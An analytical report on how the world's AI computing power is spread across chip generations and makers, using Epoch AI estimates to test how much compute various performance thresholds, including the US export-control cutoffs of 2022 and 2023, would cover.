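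The gap between product generations therefore accounts for most of the four years, and the rule rests on only two handovers. If each generation took over sales two years after the last, the formula would put a generation below half of the computing power after about 2.6 years. Turnover later sped up. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) relays that a Blackwell chip already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026.

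### Is the concentration real?

Epoch AI builds the series from a database of large AI data centers that records which GPUs each one uses and when it began operating. It multiplies the GPU counts by estimated prices and compares the result with Nvidia's data-center revenue. The known data centers account for only about 20% of the spending, so Epoch scales up the count of every GPU model by the same factor to match the total, assuming that the missing 80% has the same mix.

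That sample favors flagship chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper on the same database, counts only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the largest one at the time. The researchers' web searches included "V100 Cluster" and "A100 Cluster" but no equivalent for slower cards. The paper puts the V100 at more than 90% of installed performance from 2019 to 2021, which agrees with Epoch's series but can't confirm it, because both use the same data. The researchers chose not to analyze shares by chip type because they thought uneven coverage would distort them.

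Epoch AI tested the series by varying its assumptions about prices, delivery delays and chip lifetimes, and by dropping the largest data center in each quarter. The growth rate barely changed, but none of these tests added the kinds of cards that large training clusters rarely use.

One of those was the T4, a cheap, low-power card that Nvidia launched in 2018 for inference, which means running finished models. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2019), Huang told investors that the company had just shipped more T4s than V100s for the first time, with both at record levels. T4 sales in the following quarter were four times those of a year earlier, according to CRN's *Nvidia T4, V100 Sales Push Data Center To Double-Digit Growth*. Epoch's series has no line for the T4. The only card it lists from the T4's generation, Turing, is a workstation model with a share of about zero.

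A T4 performs 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as a V100. If data centers had half as many T4s as V100s at the start of 2020, counting them would lower Volta's share from 96% to about 77%. With equal numbers, it would be 64%. The number of T4s was probably at most about equal to the number of V100s, because the V100 had a head start of more than a year and had outsold the T4 in every quarter until late 2019. So Volta probably held a majority, but a smaller one than the 96% in the series.

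The T4 matters more when computing power is measured in H100e. It runs 8-bit arithmetic at 130 trillion operations per second, while the V100 has no fast 8-bit mode and keeps its 16-bit rating of 125 trillion. Each T4 therefore counts for slightly more than a V100, and if there were equal numbers of each, Volta would have just under half of the combined total. A rule about training large models could arguably leave T4s out because they lack the fast links that connect V100s, but leaving them out is harder to justify in a rule about AI computing power in general.

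The L40 is a clearer sign of undercounting. Epoch's series lists 0.44 units for it in late 2024, equal to about 2,400 cards. If those were all the L40s sold, the analyst forecast of $2–3 billion in L40 sales for 2023 would imply a price of about $1 million per card. Even if the forecast was several times too high, the sample evidently missed almost all L40s.

### Ampere chips slower than the A100

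Some evidence from outside the database supports Ampere's lead as a generation. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* attributes a 58% rise in yearly data-center revenue primarily to Ampere GPUs, for both training and inference. This is weaker evidence about the A100 itself, because Nvidia also sold slower Ampere cards. The A10, for example, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the same as a V100, so a cutoff between the V100 and the A100 would exclude it even though it belongs to the newer generation.

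Shipment counts suggest that there were many such cards. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023, 42% more than in 2022 (Data Center Dynamics, 2024). That implies about 2.65 million in 2022. Epoch's January 2026 table lists very roughly one million A100s and Chinese variants for 2022 and all later years combined. If both estimates are right, at least 1.6 million of the GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2022 were other models. Few of those can have been H100s, which had just launched.

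A million A100s would have supplied 75% of the year's new Nvidia computing power if those 1.6 million cards were as fast as a T4 on average, or 61% if they were as fast as an A10. This calculation is crude. It combines two firms' estimates, and Epoch's model may count some revenue from slower cards as A100 sales. Still, it suggests that a cutoff just below the A100 covered a good deal less of Nvidia's new computing power in 2022 than Ampere's 87% share of the stock would imply.

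The February 2025 series also seems to overcount chips sold late in a generation's life. Its Ampere growth in 2022 equals about 1.7 million A100s, well above the figure in the later table. A likely reason is the assumption that GPU prices fall 30% a year. Under that assumption, an A100 sells for half its launch price by 2022, so the same revenue implies twice as many chips. The assumption inflates the count of V100s sold in 2020 even more, so Ampere may have caught up with Volta somewhat before mid-2021.

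Google's TPUs are missing too, and Epoch AI notes that they may provide about as much computing power as Nvidia's chips. CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* (2024) reports a TechInsights estimate that Google shipped 2 million TPUs in 2023. If TPUs matched Nvidia's total at the end of 2022, Ampere's share would drop from 87% of Nvidia's computing power to about 44% of the two companies' combined total. The TPU v4 has a TPP of 4,400, 12% below the A100's, so a cutoff of 4,300 would have covered both chips, while a cutoff of 4,800 would have covered only the A100.

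### The October 2022 export rule

The United States chose 4,800. In a rule of October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a license to export a chip to China if it met two conditions:

- Its TPP was at least 4,800.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions and excluding ordinary memory.

The Bureau would deny most applications by default. The A100 exceeded the arithmetic cutoff of 4,800 by 4% and exactly met the link condition of 600 gigabytes per second. The V100 was far below the arithmetic cutoff. AMD said it could no longer sell its MI250 to China but believed its older MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

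The same rule sets a much lower cutoff of 8 trillion operations per second for exports to countries under anti-terrorism controls, such as Iran and North Korea. Every accelerator discussed so far exceeds it. For China, the Bureau limited the license requirement to chips that were fast and also had fast links to other chips. These links are especially useful for large training runs, in which thousands of chips must constantly exchange results.

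Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the license requirement by changing only the link. Its A800 for the Chinese market exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600, but has the same peak arithmetic speed and therefore the same TPP. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* called it a "repackaged A100 GPU". Nvidia said buyers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the faster link.

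Nvidia started production in the third quarter of 2022, before the Bureau published the rule. It already knew restrictions were coming. In August it had disclosed that an initial government ban put about $400 million in quarterly sales to China at risk (Fortune, 2023). That was roughly a tenth of its data-center revenue at the time.

A coverage curve based on arithmetic speed counts the A800 as covered at a TPP threshold of 4,800, just like the A100. The actual rule did not cover it, so Nvidia could replace its A100 sales to China with chips of equal peak speed. The A800's slower link disadvantaged buyers who trained models across many chips, but had little or no effect on those whose work fit on one chip. It is hard to tell from data-center records how many A800s Nvidia sold, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its database includes only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed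 for China.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link condition but kept the 4,800 cutoff, so the export controls now covered the A800. It explained that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI", Export Compliance Daily reported.

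## 2023 and 2024: the H100 and the chips sold below it

Hopper, the H100's generation, made up 3% of Nvidia's installed computing power in early 2023, according to Epoch AI's February 2025 series. It passed Ampere a year later and reached 77% by the end of 2024. The table gives Hopper's computing power in 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

| Quarter | Hopper | Hopper share | Ampere share |
|---|---|---|---|
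| Q1 2023 | 28 | 3% | 86% |
| Q3 2023 | 200 | 17% | 76% |
| Q4 2023 | 460 | 33% | 62% |
| Q1 2024 | 900 | 49% | 47% |
| Q2 2024 | 1,400 | 59% | 38% |
| Q4 2024 | 3,000 | 77% | 21% |

The last figure for Hopper equals about three million H100s. Epoch AI's shipment table of January 2026 lists 3.03 million H100-speed Hopper chips as shipped by the end of September 2024. The two counts agree closely because the older series assumes that a chip starts work three months after its sale.

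The shipment table implies that Hopper held 77% of Nvidia's computing power at the end of 2023, while the older series gives 33%. The three-month delay explains some of this gap, since 42% of the Hopper chips shipped by that date went out in the last quarter of 2023. But most of the gap comes from Ampere. The older series implies that about 2.8 million A100s were in use, while the shipment table lists only a million A100s and A800s, partly because it starts in 2022. If we add to the shipment table the roughly 700,000 A100s and 880,000 V100s that the older series has in use by the end of 2021, Hopper's share falls to a little over 60%, which is probably closer to the truth than either published figure. The same adjustment for the end of 2024 gives 77%, so the published figure for 2024 looks much more reliable than the one for 2023.

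### The end of 2023

In the last quarter of 2023, the H100 and the H800 supplied 83% of the computing power in Epoch's table but made up only 51% of the chips. The H800 was Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, with slower links to other chips but the same peak speed, so both count as 1.00 H100e. Google received almost as many TPU v5e chips that quarter (388,000) as Nvidia shipped H100s (422,000), but each v5e counts as 0.20 H100e, so together they supplied 14% of the computing power.

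At the end of 2023, computing power was less concentrated in high-performance chips across the total stock than among the chips sold that year, because the stock still included many A100s. The stock in Epoch's table adds up to 1.57 million H100e. Chips at or above 1.0 H100e made up 33% of the chips and 66% of the computing power.

That 66% is almost certainly too high, because the table has no data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024, and nearly everything they had sold by then was slower than an H100. A Trainium1 or an MI250X counts as 0.19 H100e, and an Ascend 910B as about 0.35. Epoch AI considers the omission minor because it puts these makers at less than 10% of chip production in early 2024 and lower before that. This is hard to reconcile with its own table, which gives them 25% of the H100e shipped in the first quarter of 2024. More than half of that 25% is Amazon chips, which Epoch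 spread evenly over the year even though Trainium2 launched only in late 2024. But even with Amazon excluded from the total, AMD and Huawei would make up 13%.

If the missing makers held 10% of the true total at the end of 2023, the share at the H100's level would be 60%. Including the A100s and V100s from before 2022 would add about 280,000 H100e and, on its own, lower the share to 56%. Both corrections together would lower it to about 51%. The older series seems to overcount some of the pre-2022 chips, so the true share is probably between 51% and 66%. Saying that H100-class chips held "two-thirds" of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2023 would therefore be too strong.

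### What filled the lower tiers in 2024

The table below lists the main chips shipped in 2024, from fastest to slowest. The counts come from Epoch AI's January table, except for Trainium2, whose count is the lower figure from Epoch's later revision.

| Chip | Units in 2024 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 201,000 | 2.53 | 508,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 325,000 | 1.32 | 429,000 |
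| Nvidia H100/H200 | 2,672,000 | 1.00 | 2,672,000 |
| AMD MI300A | 110,000 | 0.99 | 109,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 214,000 | 0.93 | 198,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 50,000 | 0.77 | 39,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 300,000 | 0.67 | 202,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | 522,000 | 0.46 | 242,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400,000 | 0.35 | 142,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 1,451,000 | 0.20 | 288,000 |
| Amazon Trainium1/Inferentia | 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 192,000 |
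| Nvidia H20 | 963,000 | 0.15 | 144,000 |

Chips at 0.20 H100e or less made up about 42% of the year's shipments and supplied 12% of its computing power. The Trainium1 row is the least certain, because the low estimate of 200,000 chips would cut its total to under 40,000 H100e.

In 2021, much of the computing power in chips slower than the A100 was in V100s, former flagships whose share soon shrank as newer chips shipped. By the end of 2024, by contrast, A100s and A800s held only about 15% of the computing power in chips slower than an H100. Most of the rest was in chips that makers had introduced since 2023 and designed to be slower or cheaper than Nvidia's flagship. The share held by slower chips of this kind doesn't dwindle as newer chips ship, because makers keep supplying more of them.

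Google, Amazon and Huawei had different reasons for making chips less powerful than the H100. Google designed the v5e as a small, low-cost chip for running finished models, and produced it alongside the v5p, which is meant for training. By Epoch's price estimates, Google paid about $2,700 for a v5e and $6,000 for a v5p. Both work out to roughly $13,000 per H100-equivalent, around half of what an H100 buyer paid. For a company that buys chips by the hundred thousand, the speed of each one matters less than the price per operation and the cost of connecting them. Amazon took the same approach with Trainium2. Huawei sold to Chinese companies that had lost access to Nvidia's best chips, and it depended partly on silicon from TSMC until tighter export controls cut off that supply.

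AMD's MI300X is the exception in this group. Its rated speed is about a third higher than an H100's, but it sold for $10,000 to $15,000, less than half the price of an H100, so a low price doesn't show which side of a cutoff a chip falls on. The MI300A combines a processor and an accelerator in one package, and AMD designed it more for scientific computing than for AI. One US supercomputer, El Capitan, contains about 44,500 of them.

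A new generation can also move a maker's chips to a different tier very quickly. Google switched production from the v5e to the v6e in late 2024 with little overlap. The v6e is 4.7 times as fast, which raised the speed of Google's low-cost chip from a fifth of an H100's to just under an H100's. In the last quarter of 2024, Google still received more v5e chips than v6e chips, 301,000 against 173,000, but the v6e chips supplied nearly three times as much computing power in total.

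### The coverage curves compared

With these counts, the covered share can be calculated for any cutoff at the end of each year.

| Cutoff (H100e) | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 66% | 69% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 14% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 8% |

At a cutoff of 1.0, the figure for the end of 2024 is 69%. It is 68% with the uncorrected January table and 71% with the low count for Trainium1.

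The share at the H100's level probably rose over the year, even though the overall figures of 66% and 69% are similar. For Nvidia and Google alone, which Epoch tracks in both years, it rose from 66% to 75%, as Nvidia shipped 2.7 million more H100s and H200s and its first Blackwell chips. Adding Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose data begin in 2024, lowers that year's figure to 69%.

Both curves drop sharply just above 1.0. At the end of 2023, no chip in the table was faster than an H100, so a cutoff slightly above 1.0 would have covered nothing. A year later, moving the cutoff from 1.0 to 1.1 would have lowered the covered share from 69% to 14%, because 55% of all tracked AI computing power was in chips exactly as fast as the H100. A legislator who rounded the H100's TPP of about 15,830 up to 16,000 would have excluded all of those chips. The MI300A misses a cutoff of 1.0 by less than 1%. A cutoff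 of 0.9 would have included both it and the TPU v6e, raising coverage by about five points.

The share covered by a cutoff of 0.3 H100e, close to the US export cutoff of 4,800 TPP, hardly changed. It also depends less on the doubtful counts, because the cutoff covers the A100 and almost all faster chips. For a cutoff measured in TPP, the main uncertainty at this level is whether Huawei's Ascend 910B, which made up 2% of the computing power, reaches 4,800.

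### Why the 2023 rule measures density

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its test of a chip's links to other chips with a test of how tightly the chip packs its computing power. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the area includes on-chip caches but leaves out separate memory stacks and any silicon made with older, flat transistors. For chips designed or marketed for data centers, the Bureau of Industry and Security set four combinations:

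| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| License | 4,800 or more | Any |
| License | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Notification | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

For sales to China, notification is a lighter requirement than a license. The exporter notifies the Bureau, which decides within 25 days whether the sale can go ahead or needs a license.

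The Bureau added the density test so that buyers couldn't replace restricted chips with a larger number of small data-center chips. For example, a chip with a TPP of 8,000 on 800 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 10. If a designer split it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,000, far below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 10 and it would still need a license. The designer would have to split the chip into six to get each one below 1,600, and the buyer would then have to connect all six to get back the speed of the original. Putting the smaller chips on a shared circuit board wouldn't avoid the license requirement either, because exporters must add up the performance of everything on the board, according to CSET.

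The Bureau could have caught small chips more simply by lowering the main cutoff to 1,600. CSET suggests that officials wanted the lower cutoff but not its side effects, because on its own it would also have covered gaming cards and discontinued data-center chips such as the V100. Older chips need more silicon for the same speed, so a density test can let them through while still restricting newer ones. The test seems to have worked as intended for older chips, since Del Sozzo and colleagues find that none of Nvidia's data-center GPUs from before 2019 falls under the controls. In its press release for the rule, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the density threshold is meant to "preempt future workarounds".

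The density tests could extend coverage only to chips with a TPP below 4,800, which made up about 12% of the tracked computing power at the end of 2024, or up to 14% if the Ascend 910B belongs with them. Google's TPU v5e accounted for over half of the 12%, and Amazon's older chips for most of the rest. Both companies use these chips in their own data centers. The H20, with 2%, was the only chip in this group designed for sale to China, and the density tests did not cover it either.

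### The H20 as a test of how makers respond

Nvidia has designed chips for China under two different export tests, which makes the tests' effects unusually easy to compare. The 2022 rule exempted chips with slow links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on the H800. It kept the chip's peak AI speed but cut its speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters mainly for scientific computing. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped about 116,000 H800s in 2023 and that Chinese buyers paid around $280,000 for a server with eight of them, close to the $270,000 price of the same server with H100s. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and worked around the slow links with software.

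Under the 2023 rule, Nvidia cut the speed instead. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold at which a chip with moderate density requires notification. At that TPP, it needs at least 740 square millimeters of silicon to keep its density under 3.2 and avoid the other notification test. That is a very large chip for 15% of an H100's speed, and it would make little sense without the rule. Nvidia was shipping the H20 by February 2024, four months after the Bureau announced the new tests.

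H20 shipments rose every quarter, from 139,000 in early 2024 to 362,000 in early 2025. The US government then blocked exports in April 2025, even though the chip was below every numerical threshold in the export rules, and shipments fell to 17,000 by the third quarter. Nvidia shipped about 1.5 million H20s in all. They account for 7% of the chips in Epoch's table through 2025 but just over 1% of the computing power (about 224,000 H100e).

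A cutoff can therefore change the distribution it was based on. Before the rule, no Nvidia data-center chip in Epoch's table was as slow as the H20, and within a year nearly a million H20s existed. A coverage curve drawn in mid-2023 would have missed this tier. A rough estimate of the effect on the curve depends on what Chinese companies would have bought otherwise. If every H20 from 2024 had been an H100, the covered share at a cutoff of 1.0 would have been 74% at the end of that year instead of 69%. That assumption is generous, because an H100 cost more than twice as much as an H20. The same money would have bought about 420,000 H100s and raised the share to 72%. At a cutoff of 0.3, the difference is about three points in either case.

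A shift of three to five points is small for a product line that sold a million units a year, because the rule pushed the new chip's performance so far down. If the Bureau had kept only the 4,800 line, Nvidia could have sold a chip twice as fast as the H20, and each sale would have put twice as much computing power outside the rule. So the density tests probably reduced the leakage considerably, although they didn't stop Nvidia from finding a gap.

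AMD also made a version of its MI300X for China, the MI308X, but it is unclear whether the company shipped many. AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter of 2025 after the US government blocked that chip too.

The H20 is much weaker evidence of how makers would respond to a cutoff that applies worldwide. Its buyers were in one country and had no legal way to buy a faster Nvidia chip, and few companies with a free choice would have accepted its high price per operation. Nvidia would also have lost nearly all of that market if it had offered only chips above the cutoff, so it was worthwhile to design a separate one. A rule that only required chips above a cutoff to report their location would burden buyers far less, and many might accept it. It could still lead makers to design chips just under the cutoff, particularly if doing so reduced speed by only a few percent.

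We also can't use the H20 to judge chips from makers outside the reach of US rules. In 2024, Huawei shipped fewer than half as many accelerators as Nvidia shipped H20s, but Huawei's chips supplied about 25% more computing power in total.

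## 2025: Blackwell and what each cutoff covers

Epoch AI's shipment table of January 2026 lists 20.7 million chips with a combined computing power of 18.08 million H100e. About 62% of that computing power shipped in 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which only began shipping in late 2024, account for 35% of the total.

The next table shows how coverage grows as the cutoff drops from the fastest chips to the slowest. The last two columns give the share of computing power and the share of chips that a cutoff set exactly at each row's speed would cover. Both shares are calculated by adding up Epoch's rows. Most TPP values are 8-bit rates multiplied by eight, but the values for the two Huawei chips, and for the MI250X, TPU v4 and TPU v4i in the last row, are 16-bit rates multiplied by 16.

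| Chips | H100e per chip | TPP | Total H100e | Computing power covered | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300, AMD MI355X | 2.53 | 40,000 | 6,445,000 | 36% | 12% |
| Google TPU v7, AMD MI350X | 2.33 | 36,900 | 282,000 | 37% | 13% |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1.32 | 20,900 | 768,000 | 41% | 16% |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 1.00 | 15,800 | 4,423,000 | 66% | 37% |
| AMD MI300A | 0.99 | 15,700 | 113,000 | 67% | 38% |
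| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 14,700 | 2,100,000 | 78% | 49% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 12,500–12,800 | 499,000 | 81% | 52% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 10,700 | 1,685,000 | 90% | 64% |
| Google TPU v5p | 0.46 | 7,300 | 308,000 | 92% | 67% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 4,480–6,400 | 209,000 | 93% | 70% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.32 | 4,992 | 321,000 | 95% | 75% |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | 3,100 | 468,000 | 97% | 86% |
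| Older and slower chips | 0.19 or less | 2,200–6,100 | 463,000 | 100% | 100% |

The last row combines Amazon's Trainium1 and Inferentia, AMD's MI250X, Nvidia's H20 and Google's TPU v4 and v4i. The Trainium2 row uses the old count of 2.5 million chips, which is corrected in a calculation later in this section.

### Where the curve drops

The share of computing power covered drops most at Blackwell, from 36% with a cutoff of 2.5 H100e to none with a cutoff of 2.6. The next biggest drop is at the H100 and its variants, where raising the cutoff from 1.00 to 1.01 H100e lowers the share by about 24 points. Raising the cutoff just past the TPU v6e lowers it by about 12 points. These last two drops both fall between 14,000 and 16,000 TPP. A cutoff of 14,000 covers 78% of the computing power, 15,000 covers 67% and 16,000 covers 41%.

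No chip in the table has a speed between 1.33 and 2.33 H100e, so a legislator could raise a cutoff from 1.4 to 2.3 without changing which of these chips it covers. A cutoff in the middle of that gap is safer than one at either end. A maker would have to slow a TPU v7 by a quarter to get under a cutoff of 1.75, but by little more than 1% to get under 2.3. Standalone B200s, which are slower than the ones in Nvidia's combined systems, might already be under 2.3.

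A new chip can fill a gap between existing ones, though. In October 2025 the US government was reportedly considering whether to let Nvidia sell China a new chip called the B30A. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, put its reported performance at half the B300's, for half the price. That would be about 1.26 H100e, between the H100 and the MI300X, where no current chip falls. Cutoffs of 1.1 and 1.3 cover the same chips today, but only the lower one would have covered the B30A. IFP, the US think tank that published the analysis, later wrote that President Trump had denied the chip to China in trade negotiations.

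The B30A would rank slightly below the MI325X by H100e but well above it by TPP. The B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic gives it a TPP of about 60,000, so the B30A, which is half a B300, would have about 30,000.

A rule also has to define what counts as one chip. If it counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs, as Nvidia has in its sales figures, each half would be rated at 1.26 H100e. A cutoff of 1.3 would then cover 6% of the world's computing power instead of 41%, while a cutoff of 1.0 would still cover both halves.

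Whoever enforces a rule with a cutoff of 1.0 H100e has to track 7.7 million chips, with an average speed of 1.55 H100e. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 adds another 7.8 million chips, which average 0.67 H100e, and raises the share of computing power covered by 29 percentage points. Covering the remaining 5.2 million chips, which average 0.18 H100e, would add five more points.

### Coverage by maker

The share of computing power that a cutoff covers differs greatly between makers. This table gives the share for each maker's own total, using the corrected count of 1.4 million Trainium2s for Amazon.

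| Maker | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 56% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| AMD | 12% | 88% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Google | 6% | 6% | 74% | 74% | 84% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 83% |
| Huawei | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% | 100% |

A cutoff at the H100's speed would therefore apply almost entirely to Nvidia and AMD chips. It would cover almost all of Nvidia's computing power but almost none of Google's, because Google's main chip of 2025 is 7% slower than an H100. It would also miss Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's two campuses for the AI developer Anthropic held about a million of them at the end of 2025. Those chips amount to roughly 700,000 H100e.

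This matters little for export controls, since Google and Amazon had used nearly all of these chips in their own data centers. It would matter a great deal for a rule meant to register the hardware behind the largest AI models, because one leading developer could stay almost entirely outside the rule while competitors with Nvidia chips could not. A cutoff of 0.65 comes much closer to treating the makers alike, but it requires tracking about 12 million chips instead of 7.7 million.

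### The export-control line at 4,800

Chips at or above the 2023 export rule's main cutoff, a TPP of 4,800, account for 95% of the computing power in Epoch's table. The slowest Nvidia chip above the cutoff is the A100. The Ascend 910B's specifications are uncertain, so the share could be 94%. Specifications for Cambricon's Siyuan 590, which the January table leaves out, also fall on both sides of the cutoff, but all 135,000 sold in 2024 and 2025 amount to about 35,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the total.

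The rule's density tests can add little to that 95%. TPU v5e chips make up half of the remaining 5%, and the H20, which the tests don't cover, makes up about a quarter.

Raising the cutoff slightly, to 5,000, would drop the A100 and A800, which together hold 1.8% of the computing power. Epoch's table starts in 2022, so this figure leaves out earlier A100s. Including the roughly 700,000 already in use by then, according to Epoch's older series, would bring the loss to about 3%. At least a million chips would no longer need tracking.

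Doubling the cutoff to 9,600 would still leave 90% of the computing power covered, since the TPU v5p, the Ascend 910B and the A100 are the only chips in between that account for a significant share of the total. Tripling the cutoff to 14,400 would leave 78% covered.

These figures describe only chips that already exist, but Nvidia would presumably design a successor to the H20 that fits just under any new limit. A cutoff of 9,600 on its own would allow a chip of about 0.6 H100e, four times as fast as the H20. The share of the world's computing power that the cutoff covers would hardly change at first, but buyers in China could get a lot more computing power from each chip.

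The 2026 rule's cutoff for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000, is at the bottom of the wide gap. Only the Blackwell chips, the TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 series exceed it, so it covers 37% of the computing power. The MI300X and MI325X are less than 1% below it, and including them would have added four percentage points.

### Corrections and error ranges

Another problem with the curve, besides the Trainium2 count, is that the table stops at different dates for different makers. Nvidia's figures end on October 26, 2025, Google's on November 2 and AMD's at the end of September, but Huawei's and Amazon's cover the full fourth quarter. This makes fast chips look scarcer than they were at the end of the year.

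A simple way to fill the gap is to assume that Nvidia and Google kept shipping at their October pace and that AMD repeated its third quarter. With the Trainium2 correction, the stock then comes to 19.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 6.7 million a year earlier. This agrees with Epoch AI's later methodology page, which gives a cumulative total of about 20 million, and with its later article about who uses the world's AI chips, which says the stock, also measured in H100e, tripled in 2025.

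The table below compares these versions. The Nvidia column replaces Epoch's counts with the four million Hopper chips and three million Blackwell chips that Nvidia's chief executive announced in October 2025. It keeps the Trainium2 correction but doesn't fill in the missing months.

| Cutoff (H100e) | January table | 1.4 million Trainium2s | Missing months filled | Nvidia's own counts | Extreme range |
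|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 37% | 39% | 44% | 43% | 30–49% |
| 1.3 | 41% | 43% | 48% | 48% | 34–54% |
| 1.0 | 66% | 69% | 71% | 70% | 59–78% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 81% | 84% | 82% | 74–88% |
| 0.65 | 90% | 90% | 91% | 90% | 85–94% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 92–97% |

The lower end of the extreme range uses the bottom of Epoch's published 90% interval for every chip at or above the cutoff and the top for every slower chip, in every quarter. The upper end does the reverse. Epoch gives no intervals for Amazon, so the range uses 10% either way for Trainium2, an error margin that Epoch suggests for Amazon's disclosure, and a total of 200,000 to one million older Amazon chips. The real errors are unlikely to all follow this pattern, especially since Epoch didn't have the cutoff in mind when it made the estimates, so the true uncertainty from these sources is probably much smaller.

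The corrections barely affect the lower end of the curve. A cutoff of 0.3 covers more than 90% of the tracked computing power in every version, and a cutoff of 1.0 always covers a clear majority. The three biggest drops also keep their order. Blackwell's low estimate is 5.5 million H100e, above the high estimate of 5.2 million for the H100 and its variants. The low estimate for the H100 group is 3.7 million, well above the TPU v6e's high estimate of 2.7 million.

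The share of the fastest chips is much less certain. The January table gives 37% at a cutoff of 2.0, which is almost certainly too low for the end of 2025. Each of the three corrections raises that figure, and together they raise it to about 48%. A reasonable estimate is that the fastest tier held between two-fifths and half of the world's AI computing power at that date.

The order of the smaller drops can also change. Trainium2 accounted for 9% of the total under the old count of those chips, more than twice the share of AMD's MI300X and MI325X combined. It accounts for 5% under the new count, and the two AMD chips could plausibly match that.

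None of these versions includes makers that Epoch doesn't track. Epoch thinks those makers likely hold at most 10% of the world's AI computing power. If they held that much, all of it in very slow chips, the covered share would fall from 69% to 62% at 1.0 and from 95% to 85% at 0.3. Coverage at the export line could therefore be closer to 85% than 95%, although the untracked chips also include faster ones such as Intel's Gaudi 3.

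### New chips in 2025

In 2025, the flagship tier (the fastest chips in volume production) consisted of Blackwell, the TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 series. Their share of new shipments was much higher than their share of the stock. The figures below use the corrected Trainium2 count, with Amazon's shipments spread evenly within each half-year.

| Quarter of 2025 | Flagship tier, new chips | Flagship tier, stock | At or above 1.0, new chips | At or above 1.0, stock |
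|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51% | 20% | 70% | 69% |
| Second | 57% | 28% | 68% | 69% |
| Third | 67% | 37% | 72% | 70% |

Using the old Trainium2 count would lower the flagship tier's share of new computing power in the third quarter from 67% to 64%. Nvidia supplied about 90% of the tier that quarter, and the TPU v7 and the MI350 series contributed about 5% each. The v7 figure is especially rough because its interval runs from 56,000 to 183,000 H100e.

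The flagship tier's share of the stock nearly doubled between March and September because so much of the stock was new. In the version that fills in the missing months, about two-thirds of the computing power at the end of 2025 had shipped that year.

This changes how much coverage a rule loses by exempting chips already in use. Suppose a rule applied only to chips shipped from the start of 2025. With a cutoff of 1.0, it would have covered 41% of the stock by the end of September, compared with 70% if it had included existing chips, because millions of H100s shipped in 2023 and 2024. With a cutoff of 2.0, the figures would have been 34% and 37%, because hardly any chips that fast existed before 2025. Regulators can therefore avoid searching for old chips if a rule targets a new generation and takes effect early enough, but by 2025 it was too late to do this at the H100's level.

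The H100-level share, by contrast, stayed at about 70% of both new computing power and the stock throughout the year. The remaining 30% of new computing power came mostly from custom chips. In the third quarter, the TPU v6e supplied 18% of all new computing power, Trainium2 6% and the Ascend 910C 3%.

### How Blackwell displaced Hopper

At the end of 2024, Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100, H200, H800 and H20) made up 82% of the computing power the company had shipped since 2022. Their share fell to 54% by the end of June 2025 and 43% by the end of September. If shipments were steady from July through September, the share fell below half around the end of July, roughly two years and ten months after Nvidia began shipping the H100 in quantity in about October 2022. Including the older A100s and V100s from before 2022 makes the date only slightly earlier.

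Epoch AI's rule of thumb from early 2025 was about four years. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the older series doesn't count a chip until three months after its sale. Adding three months puts Hopper's crossing at the end of October 2025, about three years after the first shipments. Volta and Ampere both took close to four years on that basis, so Hopper's decline was still clearly faster.

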